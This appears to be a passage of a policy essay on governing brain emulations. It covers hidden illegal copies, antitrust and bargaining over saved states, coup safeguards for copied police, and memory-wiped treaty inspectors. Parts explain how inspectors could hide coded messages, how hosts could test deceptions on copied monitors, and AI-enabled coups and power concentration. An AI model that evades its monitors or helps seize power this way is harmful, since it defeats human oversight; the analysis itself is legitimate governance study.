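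### Why a few evaders matter

Hanson imagined an upload named John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Running an upload costs $1 a year, but the law has raised the wage to $100. Hiring the workers legally would cost Smith $1 million a year. He could instead make 10,000 copies of himself and run them for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies wouldn't complain.

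Smith would save up to $990,000 a year. If inspectors catch 1% of such businesses each year, they can deter him only with a fine of about $99 million, which he probably couldn't pay. At a legal wage of $10, he would save $90,000, and a $9 million fine would be enough to deter him. The further a law pushes wages from their unregulated level, the more people gain by breaking it and the harsher the policing has to be. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold.

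A fine on the whole clan would be easier to collect. In 1994, Hanson suggested that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, and that clans could insure themselves against that liability. Members would then have a reason to watch one another, but innocent copies would pay for the guilty ones.

Hidden workers can also pay for more hidden workers. Suppose the cap is 2,500 copies and one extra copy runs in secret. It earns 1 more than its upkeep, which is enough to run a second copy the next year. If the hidden copies keep reinvesting, they will number about 850 after ten years and more than 3,000 after thirteen, even though they gradually push the wage down. A raid at that point that caught 99% of them would leave about 34, and they would be back to their previous number eight years later.

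Hanson thought inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently. They could also estimate how many workers each product needed and look for firms that seemed to have too few. Hughes replied that technology would make enforcement cheaper. He drove over the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but a tracker in every car would catch nearly everyone who sped. Voters could then decide whether they wanted the law. He accepted that voters would still have to weigh enforcement against privacy.

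Limits on copying should be easiest to enforce at the start. If one emulation needs 20,000 graphics processors, as the Asimov Press essay estimates, and each uses about a kilowatt, a single copy needs about 20 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal. If hardware improved until two processors were enough, a copy could be hidden in a cupboard.

### Monopolies over a saved state

Limits on copying keep wages up by keeping labour scarce. Competition authorities would push the other way, because competition law is meant to stop sellers from restricting supply.

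Much of competition law targets agreements between rivals. A clan with shared aims could restrict its own copying without any contract, so a court might have no agreement to strike down. If one company owned the clan, there wouldn't be two parties to conspire. If no one owned the copies, a court would have to decide whether thousands of identical lawyers were a cartel, a trade union or a single seller. Splitting the clan into two companies might achieve little, because both halves would still think alike.

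An authority could instead impose compulsory licensing, which would force the holder of a saved state to let other firms run copies for a regulated fee. In the worked example, other firms would add copies until the wage equalled upkeep plus the fee.

| Fee per copy | Copies | Wage | Holder's income from fees | Income of other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the holder's own choice) | 2,500 | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
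| 0.5 | 4,444 | 1.5 | 2,222 | 6,667 |
| 0.25 | 6,400 | 1.25 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |

Halving the fee costs the holder only 11% of its income, because many more copies pay it. The owners of land and factories gain much more than the holder loses. But if the authority sets the fee too low, nobody will pay for the next scan. Every firm that receives the file could also leak it, so it would be safer for the holder to run the copies itself and rent them out.

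Compulsory licensing would be hard to justify for free ems, because it would force a person to let strangers copy her. The government could instead pay to scan a rival. If the rival were nearly as productive, this would remove most of the leading clan's profit.

Both policies move money from the clan to other owners without raising the copies' pay. A government that wanted higher wages for ems would have to accept some scarcity and decide who profited from it.

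### Bargaining before the scan

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a different check on concentrated ownership. Journalists, researchers and other people whose work trains AI would pool their rights and appoint trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and what the companies must disclose.

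Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to companies with enough capital to exploit it. Regulators would have to confirm that bargaining groups don't break competition law, and researchers would have to better estimate how much each set of data adds to a model. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that collective action by workers could itself produce unhealthy cartels.

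The economic argument applies well to emulations, because a saved state is also information that costs little to copy. Each person's contribution would often be easier to measure, since a company could add up what the copies of one lawyer earned. If the first emulations combine data from many brains, their contributors will be in much the same position as people whose writing trains AI.

Workers who refuse to be copied would have much less bargaining power than journalists who withhold their work. If 95% of journalists withhold their work, an AI company loses most of its supply of news. If 95 of the 100 best lawyers refuse to be scanned, a firm can still copy the other five without limit. Even if each of the 100 had only a 5% chance of making a separate deal, the chance that all of them would hold out is about 0.6%. A union could have more power in an occupation where one person was far better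 than everyone else, but that person would have little need for a union.

Journalists can also withhold future articles if a company breaks its promises, whereas a scanned volunteer gives the company everything at once. Volunteers would therefore have to settle the terms beforehand and, since the first scans would be fatal, leave a trust to enforce them. The trust could hold part of the file's decryption key and refuse to release it to a company that broke the contract. This would fail if the company had secretly kept an unencrypted copy.

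Collective bargaining therefore looks more useful for securing decent conditions, such as a ban on painful experiments, than for winning a large share of the profits. A firm has less reason to look for workers outside the union when the union's demands cost it little.

### Who commands copied police and soldiers

A government could make coups harder by dividing its security staff among several authorities, such as the defence ministry, local governments and the courts. Each authority would choose different people to copy, and would control its own computers and power supply.

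*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for AI systems, spreads safeguards across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations so that they are less likely to fail together. If safeguards fail independently, the chance that an unlawful act gets past all of them is the product of the chances of it getting past each one. If they tend to fail together, that chance is higher.

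Separate commanders add little protection against a coup if their soldiers are all copies of the same person. Suppose a coup needs three forces, each with an independent 10% chance of joining. The chance that all three join is 1 in 1,000. If all three instead consist of copies of one person, who has a 5% chance of supporting the plot, the chance that all three join is at least 1 in 20.

Dividing the forces helps only if no single force can win alone, because the chance that at least one of three independent forces joins is 27%. To prevent any one from winning alone, the forces would need to be roughly equal in strength, which is expensive, and they might fight one another.

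Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups describes dangers that suggest further safeguards for ems. To keep out staff who are loyal only to the head of government, testers who answer to parliament and the courts could give copies unlawful orders in staged situations and reject any original whose copies obeyed. Outsiders, including opposition parties, could independently test the saved states for secret loyalties to the supplier. If the government had copies of a brilliant strategist, a law could give parliament, the courts and the opposition copies of that person as advisers.

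These safeguards all work only if the government keeps obeying the law. A president could declare an emergency, dismiss the testers and buy a new force from a friendly company. Legislators would have a better chance of stopping this if the existing forces had standing orders not to hand over their computers.

### What AI developers had promised by late 2026

No government appears to have adopted rules on copying or commanding emulations. The closest existing rules are those AI developers wrote for their own models.

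Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* counts an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, even if those people work for Anthropic. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, the company instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks. But the document covers only general-access models. The rule would matter most for models built for the US military, and Anthropic told TIME that those "wouldn’t necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

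OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some of these commitments cover the company's own conduct as well as the model's. For example, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT to deliberately make the model less objective, which addresses one form of secret loyalty. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman has published principles opposing the concentration of power in a few companies.

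The companies wrote these rules and can rewrite them. An article in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds, configures and sells the model, rather than with the model's character. A customer can also put pressure on a company over its rules. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) cites a report from March 2026 that Anthropic had sued to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it over restrictions on how its AI could be used.

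A supplier of copied soldiers would have to apply such a rule differently, by choosing to copy a person who would already refuse unlawful orders, because it can't easily train an em to do so. Buyers could test copies to check that choice, but they would have to trust the supplier to deliver copies of the same person.

### When other countries don't follow

Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploading would only delay it until some country allowed it. Shulman expects strict countries to drop their rules because they would otherwise fall behind permissive ones.

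Suppose countries with 90% of world output ban copying and grow by 4.3% a year, while the other 10% allow it and grow by 45%, the two growth rates in Hanson's model of machine workers. The permissive countries would catch up in less than seven years. If copying raised their growth only to 15%, they would need more than 20 years, leaving much more time to negotiate.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He wrote about AI, but the argument applies to any worker that people can buy with the economy's output. More output buys more workers, who produce still more output, so growth itself may accelerate. He illustrates this with the formula

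Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one. The table uses a k of 0.001, so a bloc with 60% of world output starts by growing at 6% a year and the rest of the world at 4%.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Rest of the world's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
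| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. If growth were steady, as in Hanson's basic model, two blocs with the same rules would keep their shares.

A country with less than half of world output couldn't win this way, because the others could trade among themselves and form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already have more than half.

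The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries can copy new technology without inventing it. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and accept a temporary loss of income. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, which might come from an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips or from a small group that has seized power in the leading country. Safeguards against coups there would therefore also protect people in other countries.

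Emulations might spread more easily than other technology, because a stolen saved state contains a finished worker. A rival would still need computers to run it and some way to make it cooperate. Controls on chips would therefore probably work better than controls on files.

Members of a winning alliance would have their own reason for restraint. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would always deter them, since a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the alliance together.

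A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Countries could agree to divide those resources while they were still roughly equal, but the agreement would be hard to enforce if one of them later had far more spacecraft than the rest.

### Inspectors who forget

Countries that want to jointly limit copying need a way to catch cheats. Human inspectors can carry home military secrets, so governments restrict where they go. Shulman proposes joint teams of em inspectors that could go almost anywhere because they would forget what they saw.

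Each country in the treaty would contribute copies of people it trusted to teams of inspectors. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and every member could check the cameras and other sensors that fed it. The inspectors would watch and test people and ems throughout the member countries, and each would have an independent way to warn the outside world about a violation. All their other messages would be short and public, to make it hard to hide codes in them. The software would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states.

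Suppose inspectors from country A visit a secret submarine base in country B. If they find no illegal ems, they report that B has complied, and the reset removes their memory of where the base is, so A doesn't learn how to attack it.

The limits on messages would have to be very strict. If inspectors could choose among four phrases each day, two weeks of reports could carry almost enough information to identify any square kilometre on Earth. It would be safer to allow only "compliant" and "violation", because inspectors using them as a code would have to raise false alarms, which would attract attention.

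Forgetting also makes inspectors worse at their jobs. A secret project that grew slowly might look harmless each day to someone who couldn't remember the day before. The software could keep an encrypted log that only a fresh team could read, but a thief might steal it.

Open-source software also can't protect inspectors from whoever owns the hardware. The host could cut their power or feed false images to their cameras, so the treaty would have to treat any interruption as a violation. More dangerously, the host might steal an inspector's saved state and test deceptions on thousands of copies until it found one that worked. Copying inspectors from many different originals would make this harder, as it does with police.

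Despite these weaknesses, the proposal could lead countries to accept some treaties they would otherwise reject. It would be most useful for finding large computing sites, which are hard to disguise, and least useful against small groups of hidden copies.

### Whether the world needs a singleton

Joint inspection could eventually unite the main powers under a single authority, called a singleton. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that humanity might need one.

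He describes two ways in which competition among uploads could go wrong. In the first, uploads buy specialised software for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for making their decisions. Those who keep doing these things themselves lose out, until there is great wealth but nobody conscious is left to enjoy it. In the second, workers stay conscious but competition eliminates humour, love, art and play because constant drudgery earns more.

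Laws to prevent the appearance of workers who give up leisure to make more copies of themselves would fail, because some people alive today would gladly do so. Bostrom would instead tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep what we value, to make their way of life more profitable. He prefers a tax to a ban because outsourcing would still be useful for many tasks.

A single country could adopt this policy but would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one grows at 20% a year while the other grows at 18% because it protects leisure. The second country's share of their combined output falls from 50% to 30% after 50 years and to about 3% after 200. If the first country's economy doubled every month, and the second's doubled nine times in every ten months, the second's share would fall to 30% in about one year and to about 3% in about four. Bostrom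 concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no competitors to punish it for being less productive.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale and that property, contracts and trade provide most of the benefits of coordination. Bostrom can accept much of this, because his singleton could be a stable alliance or even a widely shared moral code, and its members could disagree about most things. But contracts can't bind a country that refuses to sign. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson himself said that a high legal wage for uploads would require global governance, because otherwise some countries would become "free wage zones".

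Hanson and Bostrom disagree more deeply about whether competition would produce something terrible. Hanson expects uploads to remain recognisably human, because engineers could change them only slightly. He also expects them to value life even when it is hard. Bostrom's first scenario requires engineers to divide minds into parts that work well separately. He concedes that human-sized minds might be the most efficient. If so, competition would make uploads poor and hard-working, but not unconscious.

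A singleton would also be the greatest possible concentration of power. Bostrom warns that it could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Shulman expects it to reduce the dangers of unlimited competition but increase the danger that bad values take over. Even a singleton meant only to limit copying would need access to every computer that could run an em and enough force to shut those computers down, and whoever controlled that access and force could use them for other purposes.

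A treaty with an expiry date and separate national inspectors would be safer, because members could leave if it became oppressive. It would be weaker for the same reason, since a country that left could start copying freely. Loyal copied police could make a permanent dictatorship possible much sooner than Bostrom's scenarios, which depend on technology that emulations don't require. That is a strong reason to begin with limited treaties and put off anything irreversible.
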